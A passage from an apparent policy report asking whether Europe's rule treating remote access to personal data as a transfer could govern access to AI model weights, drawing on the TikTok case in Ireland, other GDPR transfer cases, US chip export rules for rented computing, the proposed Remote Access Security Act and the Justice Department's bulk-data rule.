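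| Cloud processing of readable data: no effective measure found | Confidential computing | Physical attacks, faulty approved software, misuse through prompts |
| Staff abroad who view readable data: no effective measure found | Accounts that cannot read the weights, and a low cap on outgoing data | Use of the model on the host's machines, and what staff learn from code |
| Tamper-proof logs and a duty to report official demands | The same, with accounts that close automatically | Anything copied before the alarm |

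## How the remote-access rule has been enforced

The main test of the remote-access rule involves staff abroad who view readable data, a situation for which the EDPB could think of no effective technical measure. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) decided that TikTok had broken Chapter V of the GDPR by letting colleagues in China open European users' data stored on servers outside China. *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million*, a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the case as the first transfer enforcement to concern remote access rather than storage. The DPC has since won most of the legal argument in court, but by mid-2026 it had not managed to stop the access.

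### Servers in Singapore, staff in China

The DPC supervises TikTok because the company has its main European establishment in Ireland. *The TikTok decision* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reports that TikTok told the DPC during ordinary supervision that employees in China could access personal data stored outside the country. The DPC opened an inquiry on 14 September 2021. The inquiry covered access between 29 July 2020 and 17 May 2023, when the DPC sent TikTok its provisional findings.

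The data were on servers in Singapore and the United States, so they had left Europe before anyone in China opened them. According to Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* (2026), which also lists servers in Malaysia, staff of ByteDance, TikTok's parent group, used the data for research, analytics, security, payments, content moderation, and customer and technical support. Those staff worked for separate companies in the group, so the companies were separate recipients under the EDPB's test.

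TikTok had signed the Commission's standard clauses with those companies and had written transfer impact assessments with a leading Chinese law firm. The assessments accepted that several Chinese laws, including the National Intelligence Law and the Counter-Espionage Law, fell short of EU standards. TikTok argued that those laws did not matter in this case because, under a territoriality principle in Chinese law, the authorities could compel people in China to hand over data stored in China, but not data stored abroad that those people only viewed.

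The DPC answered that viewing data from China means processing them in China, because a record has to reach the computer that displays it. Bateman explains in *Data transfers at the Irish courts*, a podcast on data protection, that the High Court later agreed, treating data loaded briefly into the memory of an engineer's laptop in Beijing as processed there. TikTok's assessments had not dealt with what the Chinese authorities could do while the data were in the laptop's memory.

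The Data Protection Commission (DPC) found that TikTok had infringed the GDPR by failing to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" essentially equivalent protection for European users' data. The DPC did not have to show that Chinese officials had ever obtained any of the data, and TikTok says they have never asked for it. TikTok had encrypted the data, but Simmons & Simmons explains that the DPC saw this as a general security measure that did not address lawful demands from officials. TikTok also could not use the GDPR's exceptions for special situations, because they cover occasional transfers and this access was continuous.

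The point about the laptop's memory would be weaker for model weights, because the engineer in Bengaluru can restart or run a model without any weights reaching her laptop. A developer could repeat TikTok's territoriality argument on stronger facts, but would still have to consider whether officials could order her to retrieve the weights.

The DPC fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for not informing users properly. TikTok's October 2021 privacy policy did not name China or explain that staff there could open data stored in other countries. TikTok corrected this in December 2022 by listing remote access from Brazil, China, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and the United States. In setting the fines, the DPC treated TikTok as highly negligent even though the company had carried out assessments. It gave moderate weight in TikTok's favour to the cost of complying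 with its orders to suspend the transfers and stop any processing in China of data that had arrived through remote access.

### What TikTok disclosed in April 2025

Throughout the inquiry, TikTok had told the DPC that it did not store European users' data in China. In February 2025 it discovered that it had stored a limited amount there. It told the DPC in April, after the DPC had sent its draft decision to the other European authorities. None of them objected, and the DPC adopted the final decision on 30 April.

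TikTok said it had deleted the data. In its statement of 2 May, the Data Protection Commission (2025) said it was taking the matter very seriously and considering further action. It left the decision confined to remote access, and on 4 July opened a second inquiry into whether the storage was lawful. That inquiry has apparently not yet led to a decision.

The DPC had therefore been examining a partly wrong account for more than three years. The finding against TikTok did not depend on the error, because the remote access was unlawful anyway. But the storage in China undermines TikTok's main defence more directly than anything the DPC said in reply. If, as TikTok accepted, Chinese authorities can compel the production of data stored in China, the territoriality principle did not protect the data on those servers.

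### An order that has not taken effect

TikTok appealed in May 2025, on 11 grounds. Under Irish law an appeal automatically postpones payment of the fine but not compliance with orders, so TikTok also asked the High Court for a stay. It said the order would cost it $3 billion (The Irish Times, *DPC order will cost TikTok $3bn in losses, court told*, 2025), about five times the fine. The DPC replied that the transfers put the fundamental rights of 159 million monthly users at risk. A temporary stay applied from June, and in November the judge, Mulcahy (2025), ruled on TikTok's request in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*. RTÉ reports that the court granted the longer stay because the risk to users was limited and temporary, while TikTok's losses would be nearly impossible to quantify.

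The DPC appealed the stay to the Supreme Court and lost in April 2026, though it won a stricter test for future cases. According to Matheson's *Raising the bar*, a company that wants to postpone an order affecting many people must now show a strong case rather than an arguable one. Compliance costs, even unrecoverable ones, are normally treated as a cost of doing business in a regulated industry. Mr Justice Murray did not decide whether TikTok's case was strong. He thought that if it was, a stay would have been justified, because the risks to users were not significant and the impact on TikTok would have been "immense". TikTok had spoken of relocating thousands of employees.

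A court applying this test to foreign access to frontier weights might well refuse a stay. The developer with twelve people in Bengaluru could move their work to Frankfurt at a tolerable cost, and any copy of the weights made during the appeal would stay abroad no matter who won.

Mulcahy decided most of the appeal on 3 June 2026 and upheld both findings of infringement. TikTok had argued that an exporter only has to satisfy itself that the data are protected. The judge considered that unworkable. He reasoned that if the law requires an assessment, "it must be a requirement to carry out an adequate assessment", and that a regulator can check whether the assessment is adequate. Arthur Cox adds that the DPC did not have to study Chinese law independently, because finding a gap in TikTok's analysis was enough.

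This helps regulators considerably, and it would help with model weights too. A regulator would rarely win if it had to prove what a foreign intelligence service can and will do, but it could win using the developer's own documents if it only had to show that the developer had overlooked a manager who can create accounts.

However, the DPC had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and had not explained why the pseudonymisation and other privacy measures in Project Clover, TikTok's European data security programme, did not justify a different order. The judge thought these mistakes might have affected the orders but not the findings of infringement, so he cancelled the orders and sent the question back to the DPC. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* points out that TikTok could meanwhile keep moving European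 data to China. As of 30 June, the DPC was to decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue fresh sanctions, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026).

The High Court has not yet settled how much TikTok must pay, although some reports said that the June judgment had also upheld the fines. Mulcahy gave a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June. On 29 July he referred four questions about Article 83, the GDPR's provision on fines, to the Court of Justice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. Newman (2026) had reported earlier that month, in *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*, that the High Court would get the Court of Justice's guidance before deciding TikTok's appeal.

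### Meta, Uber and Google Analytics

The other main transfer cases all involved American companies and data sent to computers in the United States. Staff there could presumably view the data too, but none of these cases depended on whether they could.

| Case | Was remote viewing the issue? | Conduct examined | Penalty | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok (Ireland, 2025) | Yes, by group staff in China | July 2020 to May 2023 | €485 million for the transfers, €45 million for poor notice, and orders to stop | The High Court upheld the infringements, cancelled the orders and referred questions on the fines |
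| Meta (Ireland, 2023) | No, Meta stored the data in the US | From July 2020 until the decision | €1.2 billion and orders to stop | Meta challenged the decision, and a new EU-US arrangement overtook the suspension |
| Uber (Netherlands, 2024) | No, Uber stored the data in the US | August 2021 to November 2023 | €290 million | Uber said it would contest the fine |
| Google Analytics (Austria, France and Italy, 2022) | No, visitors' browsers sent data to Google | Use of the tool after *Schrems II* | Orders and reprimands, without fines | The new EU-US arrangement largely removed the objection |

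Meta's case continued the dispute that Max Schrems had begun in 2013. After the *Schrems II* judgment of July 2020, Meta's Irish company kept sending Facebook users' data to its American parent under the standard clauses. The DPC opened an inquiry in August 2020. It proposed to suspend the transfers without fining Meta, because it considered a fine disproportionate. Some other European authorities objected, and the EDPB required the DPC to impose a fine. In May 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion, then the largest fine under the GDPR, and gave it five months to suspend the transfers.

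The Dutch regulator fined Uber in August 2024 for how it transferred data about its European drivers, including their locations, payment details and identity documents, and in some cases criminal and medical records. More than 170 French drivers had complained through a human rights organisation. Uber had removed the standard contractual clauses from its internal agreement in August 2021 and for more than two years used no other legal tool for the transfers.

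Uber argued that the Commission's new clauses did not cover its American company, which already had to obey the GDPR. The Dutch regulator did not accept that the lack of suitable clauses excused Uber from having any safeguard. That is consistent with the EDPB's reading, but it is easy to feel some sympathy for Uber, which was fined €290 million partly because it took the clauses' stated scope literally.

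The Google Analytics decisions arose from 101 complaints that noyb filed in August 2020. A website that uses the tool makes each visitor's browser send Google an identifying number, an IP address and some technical details. Austria's regulator published its decision in January 2022, and the French and Italian regulators followed in February and June. They found the extra safeguards inadequate, partly because Google held the encryption keys.

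These three regulators acted against the websites but did not fine them. Sweden did impose fines in 2023, the largest being 12 million kronor on the telecoms company Tele2. The Austrian regulator dismissed the complaint against Google itself, reasoning that Chapter V places the duties on the exporter, not the importer. If a rule for weights worked the same way, the developer would be liable for giving the support firm access, but the firm would not be liable under that rule for accepting it.

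### The new arrangement for the United States

On 10 July 2023 the European Commission found that the United States adequately protected personal data sent to companies in the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. President Biden had issued an order the previous October that limited American intelligence agencies to necessary and proportionate surveillance and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. American companies join by certifying to the Commerce Department that they follow the framework's principles.

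A European exporter can now send data to a certified American company, or let that company's staff view it remotely, without standard clauses or an impact assessment. If the company is not certified, the exporter still needs both, but it can rely on the Commission's findings about American law. If the support engineer worked for a certified firm in Boston instead of the firm in Bengaluru, opening the same record stored in Frankfurt would still be a transfer, but it would be much easier to justify.

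The framework gave Meta a new legal basis for its transfers about three months before the company had to suspend them. Uber ended its infringement by joining the framework in November 2023. Both companies' fines concerned earlier conduct, so these changes did not undo them. No such arrangement exists for China, so TikTok has had to rely on its clauses and its own safeguards.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the adequacy decision. He argued that the Review Court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, a ruling that Mondaq's *Data transfers in 2025* lists among the year's main developments. It found that the limits on dismissing the Review Court's judges were sufficient and that judicial review after collection was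 enough. It assessed the decision on the law and facts of July 2023, so it did not take into account later events in Washington, such as the weakening of other oversight bodies. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025.

Europe's assessment of American law changed between June and August 2023, while Meta's servers and engineers stayed much the same. If remote access counts as a transfer, someone has to assess the destination, and in practice that assessment determines whether the access can continue. A government that applied the remote-access rule to model weights would also need a way to assess destinations, and would have to expect its assessments to change with diplomacy.

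### How the regulators found out

In the noyb, Uber and Schrems cases, people outside the company had some evidence to start from. Anyone with a web browser can see that a website sends data to Google, so noyb could assemble 101 complaints in a month. Uber's drivers knew that the company held their documents, and Schrems had read about American surveillance in the press.

Users cannot tell when someone in China logs in to a server in Singapore. The DPC learned from TikTok about both the remote access and the storage of data in China. This shows that supervision can make a company disclose things it would rather not, and TikTok deserves some credit for correcting its evidence at such an awkward time. But the case is poor evidence that a regulator would catch a company that said nothing, and a single case cannot show how many other companies let staff abroad view European data without proper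 safeguards.

A regulator overseeing access to weights would be in a similar position. Customers cannot see who administers the model they are using, so the regulator would depend on the developer's own logs unless it had the power and the staff to inspect the systems. The DPC's error over Project Clover suggests that the regulator would also need people who can explain, to a judge's satisfaction, why a particular technical safeguard is or isn't good enough.

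### Five years and two hours

The DPC adopted its decision three years and seven months after it opened the inquiry, and four years and nine months after the start of the period it examined. Nearly two years of the inquiry passed between its provisional findings and its draft decision. The DPC gave TikTok six months to comply, but the courts suspended the orders before the deadline and later cancelled them. At the end of June 2026, 14 months after the decision, no order required TikTok to stop.

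A connection that can copy a model's weights in 2.2 hours could copy them nearly 19,000 times in four years and nine months. Even under the low cap suggested for the engineers in Bengaluru, a thief could copy the weights in just over half the time the DPC took to reach its decision.

The comparison is a little unfair to the DPC. TikTok's access was continuous, so an order against the company can still protect data that users create next year, whereas an order about weights would protect only later versions of the model. Much of the delay also came from procedures that a company facing a fine of this size is entitled to, such as a chance to answer provisional findings.

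Regulators can also move faster when they consider a case urgent. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, the AI model offered on the social network X, and X agreed within days to suspend the processing. That dispute was not about transfers, but it shows that an authority can stop a practice quickly if it knows about the practice and the company agrees to stop. Model weights could be copied over a fast connection in less than a few days, which strengthens the case for requiring permission before the first login.

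### Do the fines deter?

By September 2026 the DPC had fined companies about €4.5 billion, for transfers and other matters, but had collected barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Meta had therefore not paid its €1.2 billion fine by then, more than three years after the decision. Irish fines become payable only once a court confirms them.

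An unpaid fine can still influence a company. *TikTok's Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (The Irish Times, October 2026) reported that TikTok's Irish arm had set aside more than €900 million for legal matters. Most of that may well be for two DPC fines totalling €875 million, one for the transfers and an earlier one of €345 million over children's data. A company that sets aside that much evidently takes the possibility of paying seriously, though delay also lets it keep using the money for years.

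TikTok seems to have feared the order more than the fine, since it estimated that the order would cost several times as much. A developer might likewise fear losing its foreign engineers or a data centre abroad more than a fine. The threat of such an order would be more credible than in TikTok's case if the order could take effect during an appeal.

Project Clover may be the best evidence that enforcement changes behaviour. TikTok launched the programme in 2023, during the inquiry, to store European data in Europe and restrict access from China, and has announced €12 billion in spending on it. But several governments were banning TikTok from officials' phones at the time, and the United States was threatening to ban it altogether, so nobody can say how much of the programme is due to the DPC. It is even harder to count the companies that responded to the case by quietly moving their support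 work to Europe or deciding not to open remote-access accounts.

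## Controlling remote access without calling it a transfer

A government can control remote access without calling it a transfer. It can control something the access depends on, such as chips, or pass a law about access itself. The United States has done the first for rented computing power and the second for bulk personal data. A bill in Congress would also let the Commerce Department restrict remote access to almost anything subject to its export rules, possibly including hosted models.

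### Renting chips instead of buying them

American export controls keep Chinese AI developers from freely buying the best American chips, but until November 2026 the developers could usually rent them. A developer in Hangzhou could send its training text and programs to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and under BIS's older opinions on cloud computing the data centre was only selling a service. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the American think tank IAPS, cites reports that China might be renting the equivalent of 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That would add about 60 per cent to its supply of advanced computing power.

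BIS's rule on rented computing power, in force since 19 November 2026, added section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris but not an independent French firm with Chinese engineers, and nobody has to check the engineers' nationality. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

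In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from a person's efforts to avoid finding out. A server maker therefore cannot protect itself by not asking who a data centre's customers are.

Under the rule, the exporter needs a licence for the chips, but the developer in Hangzhou does not need one to log in. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, is therefore wrong to describe the rule as treating remote access to chips as an export. The difference matters if the chips never leave the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can lawfully build data centres there and use them from abroad. In that case no chips are exported, so section 744.24 has no export to restrict.

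The rule comes closest to treating access as a transfer when a data centre changes its customers. Suppose the Malaysian data centre bought its chips to serve local banks and later rents them to the developer in Hangzhou. That change of use is an in-country transfer, so the data centre may need a licence even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster says this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. But the item transferred is still the hardware, and the rule does not treat the developer as having received any software or weights.

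*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule materially narrows the older cloud opinions without entirely overturning them. A data centre operator can still say it sells a service, but it may no longer be able to get the chips needed to provide that service.

### What 12,000,000 TPP means

A data centre supplies a significant volume if it provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip since 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

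989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the threshold. The 670,000 H100s in the reports that IAPS cites have a combined TPP nearly 900 times the threshold.

At 40 per cent of their top speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the amount of training at which BIS's withdrawn control on weights began, so a Chinese developer that stays under the rule's threshold cannot train a frontier model in a useful time. But it could run an existing one. A model with a trillion weights fits on about eight B200s, so 333 B200s could run about 40 copies. The rule is therefore fairly well designed to slow the training of a rival model, but it would do little to stop someone from running stolen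 weights.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing its chips between two buildings. BIS also counts "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition works well for training, because thousands of chips working on one model must constantly exchange results. It works less well against a company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres to answer customers' questions, because those chips do not need to communicate with each other.

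BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what an online shop or social network shows next, because it does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption reduces the rule's burden on ordinary commerce, but it also requires data centres to look more closely at what their customers do. ByteDance, for example, runs recommender systems and also develops language models, so a data centre with ByteDance as a customer would need to know which of the two it was using the chips for.

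Data centres that were already supplying such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat is again that they may not be able to buy the next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

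BIS issued the rule in interim final form, so it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that this lets the Commerce Department bypass much of the normal process. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues.

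### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so that BIS could also control remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

In the House definition, quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, remote access means a foreign person's access through a network connection to an item covered by the export regulations, "from a location other than where the item is physically located". The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

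The House bill's definition covers any foreign user who is somewhere other than where the item is, whether or not there is a border between them. It would cover a Chinese company remotely using chips in Virginia wherever its staff were, which would close the gap in section 744.24. It would also cover a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa who logged in to a server in Oregon. The GDPR's transfer test, by contrast, requires an importer in a third country.

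The Act would restrict nothing until BIS issued regulations choosing the items, countries and licence requirements, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a July analysis by the law firm Freshfields. Freshfields also reads the bill as requiring at least negligence about whether someone is using the item remotely, so a host that took reasonable care would have a defence.

### Could the Act cover a hosted model?

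The House text could probably cover a hosted model. A customer in Milan who sends prompts to a model in Oregon is a foreign person using a network connection from another place. The main doubt is whether receiving only answers counts as access to an item. The bill refers to the risk from "the use of the item", which suggests that running a program is enough even if the user gets no copy. Baker McKenzie reads the definition as including software used online, and IAPS concludes that such wording would in effect give BIS power over access to AI models.

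The June 2026 order was an attempt to exercise that power by calling the use of two hosted models an export. Under the House bill, the department could have based the same restriction on remote access if the Secretary had made the required finding and BIS had written regulations that covered it. That would have been a sounder legal basis, but it would not have helped Anthropic identify which of its users were foreign.

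The Senate text is much narrower. According to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, the bill covers remote access only by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It applies when they use an item on the department's control list through cloud infrastructure such as servers, processors and storage. The bill's examples of high-risk activity include surveillance that undermines human rights, training AI models that could enable automated cyber attacks, and using tools designed for offensive cyber operations.

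The Senate text seems not to cover a hosted model, because the user gets a finished program rather than infrastructure, and because the control list has had no entry for weights since BIS removed 4E091. The text would not cover the engineer in Bengaluru either, because India is not a listed country.

IAPS thinks the Senate definition is too narrow even for chips. It would cover a Chinese company that rents bare machines to train a model, but not one that trains the same model through a managed service that runs the machines for it. IAPS recommends adding services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" a model. The change makes sense for training, but a lawyer could argue that anyone who calls a hosted model through an API is operating it, with the chips it runs on as the listed item. A clause meant for rented computing power might then cover hosted models too, at least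 for users from the four countries.

At the end of July, Freshfields thought the Act had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed the Act among forthcoming legislation.

### Access to bulk personal data

The United States already has a law that defines access without relying on the idea of export. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), now Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, restricts dealings in this data with China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Like the GDPR in Europe, it protects people's data, but its purpose is national security, and Americans cannot waive it by consenting.

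The rule defines access as logical or physical access, including the ability to obtain, read, copy, decrypt, edit or otherwise view or receive data in any form. Because the ability is enough, an unused account probably counts, as it does under the EDPB's guidelines. The definition also includes the ability to "alter the state of" data, so it covers an administrator who can change or delete records without reading them.

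The rule applies only to government-related data or large amounts of data. The minimum amount is lower for more sensitive data, so the rule covers the genomes of more than 100 Americans but health data only if they come from more than 10,000.

The Department of Justice prohibits some dealings, such as selling bulk data to a company in a listed country. It permits others, including employment, investment and vendor agreements that give access to such data, if they meet security requirements. If an American hospital group hired a support firm in Shenzhen, it would have to keep the firm's staff from seeing readable patient data, for example by encrypting or masking it. The hospital group would also need yearly audits, but it would not have to apply for a licence.

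The same requirements would apply to an employee living in Beijing and to the outside firm, even though only the firm's access would be a transfer under the EDPB's test.

Encryption also has a different legal effect under the Justice Department's rule than under export controls. BIS treats some encrypted files as never having been exported. The Justice Department ignores security measures when it decides whether someone has access, then requires those measures as a condition of the transaction. A company therefore cannot avoid the rule by saying that the data are encrypted, and an auditor can check whether the encryption works.

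One example in the rule concerns an AI chatbot that can reproduce the health data it was trained on. The American subsidiary of a company from a listed country sells subscriptions to the chatbot worldwide, including to its parent. The Department of Justice considers this a prohibited sale of data if the subsidiary knew or should have known that subscribers could extract the data by prompting. This reasoning resembles the European position that a model contains personal data if someone is reasonably likely to extract it. The Department's reasoning does not cover a model whose answers are dangerous but contain no personal data.

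### Limits that companies set themselves

A developer can restrict access through its terms of service without waiting for any of these laws. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China and other unsupported regions to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. A Chinese company's subsidiary would therefore break the terms by using Anthropic's services, even if all its staff were in Singapore. OpenAI's published list of countries where customers may use its services does not include China.

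Such terms cover ordinary chat as well as more extensive access, and the developer can close an account without proving its case to an official. But the developer still has to find out who owns the customer, and people who use fraudulent accounts are unlikely to disclose that honestly. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 came after the ownership limit. Anthropic can also change its terms at any time, so they are not a dependable substitute for a security law.

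Nvidia has tried something similar for chips. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company told cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. That would cap the share of a provider's revenue that comes from China, but not the amount of computing power Chinese customers get. A provider with 100,000 H100s that charged everyone the same price could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 64 times the amount that section 744.24 allows without a licence.

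### Headquarters, volume, knowledge and kind of data

| Measure | Who it covers | Minimum | Regulated act |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's chip rule | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country | More than 12,000,000 TPP | Exporting, reexporting or transferring chips |
| Remote Access Security Act, House text | Foreign persons | None | Network access to an item under the export rules, after a finding of serious risk |
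| Remote Access Security Act, Senate text | People and companies from four countries | None | Access to a listed item through cloud infrastructure |
| Justice Department rule | Six governments, companies based there or at least half owned from there, residents and certain staff | Depends on the kind of data | An agreement that gives access |
| Anthropic's terms | Customers in unsupported regions and companies more than half owned from there | None | Using the service |

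The ownership tests can produce different results for the same company. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20 per cent of a Singapore firm. The firm has no Chinese parent, so it may fall outside section 744.24, although BIS expects exporters to examine indirect ownership and control. The Justice Department adds the shares together, so the firm counts as 60 per cent Chinese-owned and falls within the department's rule. Anthropic would probably reach the same result under its terms.

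A rule for frontier models needs no minimum volume, because one copy of the weights gives someone the whole model. A minimum makes sense for chips, since a developer with ten times as many can train roughly ten times as fast, and for personal data, since a foreign intelligence service can do more with a million health records than with one. The Justice Department's other idea, setting a stricter limit for more sensitive data, is more useful for models. A government could require more of a developer whose model can find serious software vulnerabilities than of one whose model can only summarise documents, if it could reliably test for the difference.

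Each government test allows for honest mistakes, but in different ways. A chip exporter may escape liability if it had no reason to suspect who the final customer was. The Justice Department applies its prohibitions to people who knew or reasonably should have known, which is close to the negligence standard that Freshfields finds in the House bill. A host deceived by a reseller would probably have a defence under these tests, but it would have to show what checks it had made.

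### What the chip rule costs

Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

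That figure is too rough to use as the cost of controlling remote access. Delayed business may resume once companies have licences. The same rule also requires a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. The halted shipments may owe more to that requirement than to section 744.24. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the shipping requirement if they file monthly reports, which spares American cloud providers some of the cost that their foreign competitors face.

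A broader objection is that the United States benefits from renting chips to Chinese developers. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, another SemiAnalysis article, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue that American companies earn the profits while the government can monitor the developers and cut them off almost instantly. They also think a developer with access to Nvidia chips has slightly less reason to switch to Chinese ones. They support some restrictions, but not ones designed like the Remote Access Security Act.

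The argument about control is strong while the developer still needs the chips, because closing the developer's account in the middle of training could waste months of work. But once training ends, the developer can download the weights and run them elsewhere, so closing the account then affects only its next model. Monitoring is also harder than the argument implies. A cloud company that rents out bare machines may see how much electricity and network traffic a customer uses without knowing what the customer is training.

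### Smuggling and inspection

Nanos and colleagues say in SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China despite the existing controls. As public evidence, they note that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the difference arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. The category also includes ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server.

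If smuggling on this scale is possible, a rule about rented chips may lead some Chinese companies to smuggle more. The rule would still raise their costs, because smugglers charge for the risk and the companies would have to find a data centre for the servers. A company that depends on smuggling also cannot plan a large training run as confidently as one that signs a rental contract.

*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, asks how much of the problem the government could solve by enforcing the old rules better. The question is fair, especially since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which BIS has to administer. BIS officials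 can count the chips in a Malaysian data centre, but they need the operator's contracts and logs to find out who is renting them.

The threshold makes the job easier. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 760 of them cost about $13 million a year, and few customers spend that much without leaving records. BIS also requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers first. It has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or new limits on chips, which gives their governments a reason to help.

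All of this depends on operators wanting more chips. An operator that plans to expand has good reason to cooperate with BIS, but one that already has all the chips it needs has less reason to.

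## Does the personal-data rule carry over? The argument and the hard cases

American regulators have mostly controlled remote access by naming the chips, data or customers they worry about. A government that wanted one general rule could instead borrow the EU's rule on personal data. In *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, Kim (2026), a specialist in American and South Korean export controls, points out that data protection law in both the EU and South Korea already covers making data accessible from abroad, while export control is still built around shipments and disclosures. In one of Kim's examples, a company trains a model on a server in Seoul, and a researcher at an affiliate in Silicon Valley logs in to study its design or train it further. Kim argues that who can reach and exploit the technology now matters more than where a company stores it.

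Kim is mainly concerned with computing power, so the argument for model weights needs some extra steps. In full, it might run like this:

1. The law should follow who can reach a thing, not where it is stored.
2. Someone who views personal data obtains the thing that the law protects.
3. Someone with remote access to a model does the same.
4. The exporter can assess the recipient's country and close any gaps in protection.
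5. Penalties after the event deter exporters well enough.

The first three premises concern what counts as a transfer, and the last two concern how regulators handle one. A government could therefore reject the last two and still use the European definition with a different procedure, such as a licence.

### Who can reach it

The best argument for counting remote access as a transfer is that it stops a company from avoiding the rule by leaving the data in place and having someone abroad read it. The argument is even stronger for weights, because someone who logs in from Bengaluru and copies the file ends up with exactly what a courier would have delivered.

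However, location still matters, because police can enter a data centre in their own country but not one abroad. Location is also easier to check. Kolja Brockmann, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes that transfers of software and technology are much harder for authorities to detect than shipments of goods, and that authorities need specialised audits with digital forensics to prove a violation.

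A supporter can reply that location is part of the question of access, because an officer who can seize a machine can reach what is on it. The EDPB treats it that way, counting storage with a cloud provider outside the EEA as a transfer, as well as remote viewing. The premise is sound if it means that location alone is not enough, but regulators still need to ask where the machines are. The reply also doesn't remove the cost of the forensic work.

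### What a viewer of personal data gets

Someone who reads a patient's diagnosis knows it and can't be made to forget it. One could object that viewing records gives far less than having the database. An engineer who opens ten records a day, 250 days a year, would take 400 years to view a million customers' records, whereas a company with the database can sort and match all of them in minutes.

But data protection law protects each person individually. A patient whose record the engineer has opened is not helped by the other 999,999 records staying private, and an official looking for one dissident needs only one record. The premise therefore holds for personal data, because even a thousandth of the customer database is a thousand useful records. That reason does not apply to weights, since a thousandth of a model's weights is useless to almost everyone.

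### What someone with access to a model gets

An engineer who can copy all the weights can obtain a complete working model. She does not need to understand the numbers, because a computer can run them. The comparison with viewing personal data therefore holds for this kind of access, but it fails for a colleague who can only restart a stalled program. A rule should therefore depend on what an account permits rather than on whether someone has one.

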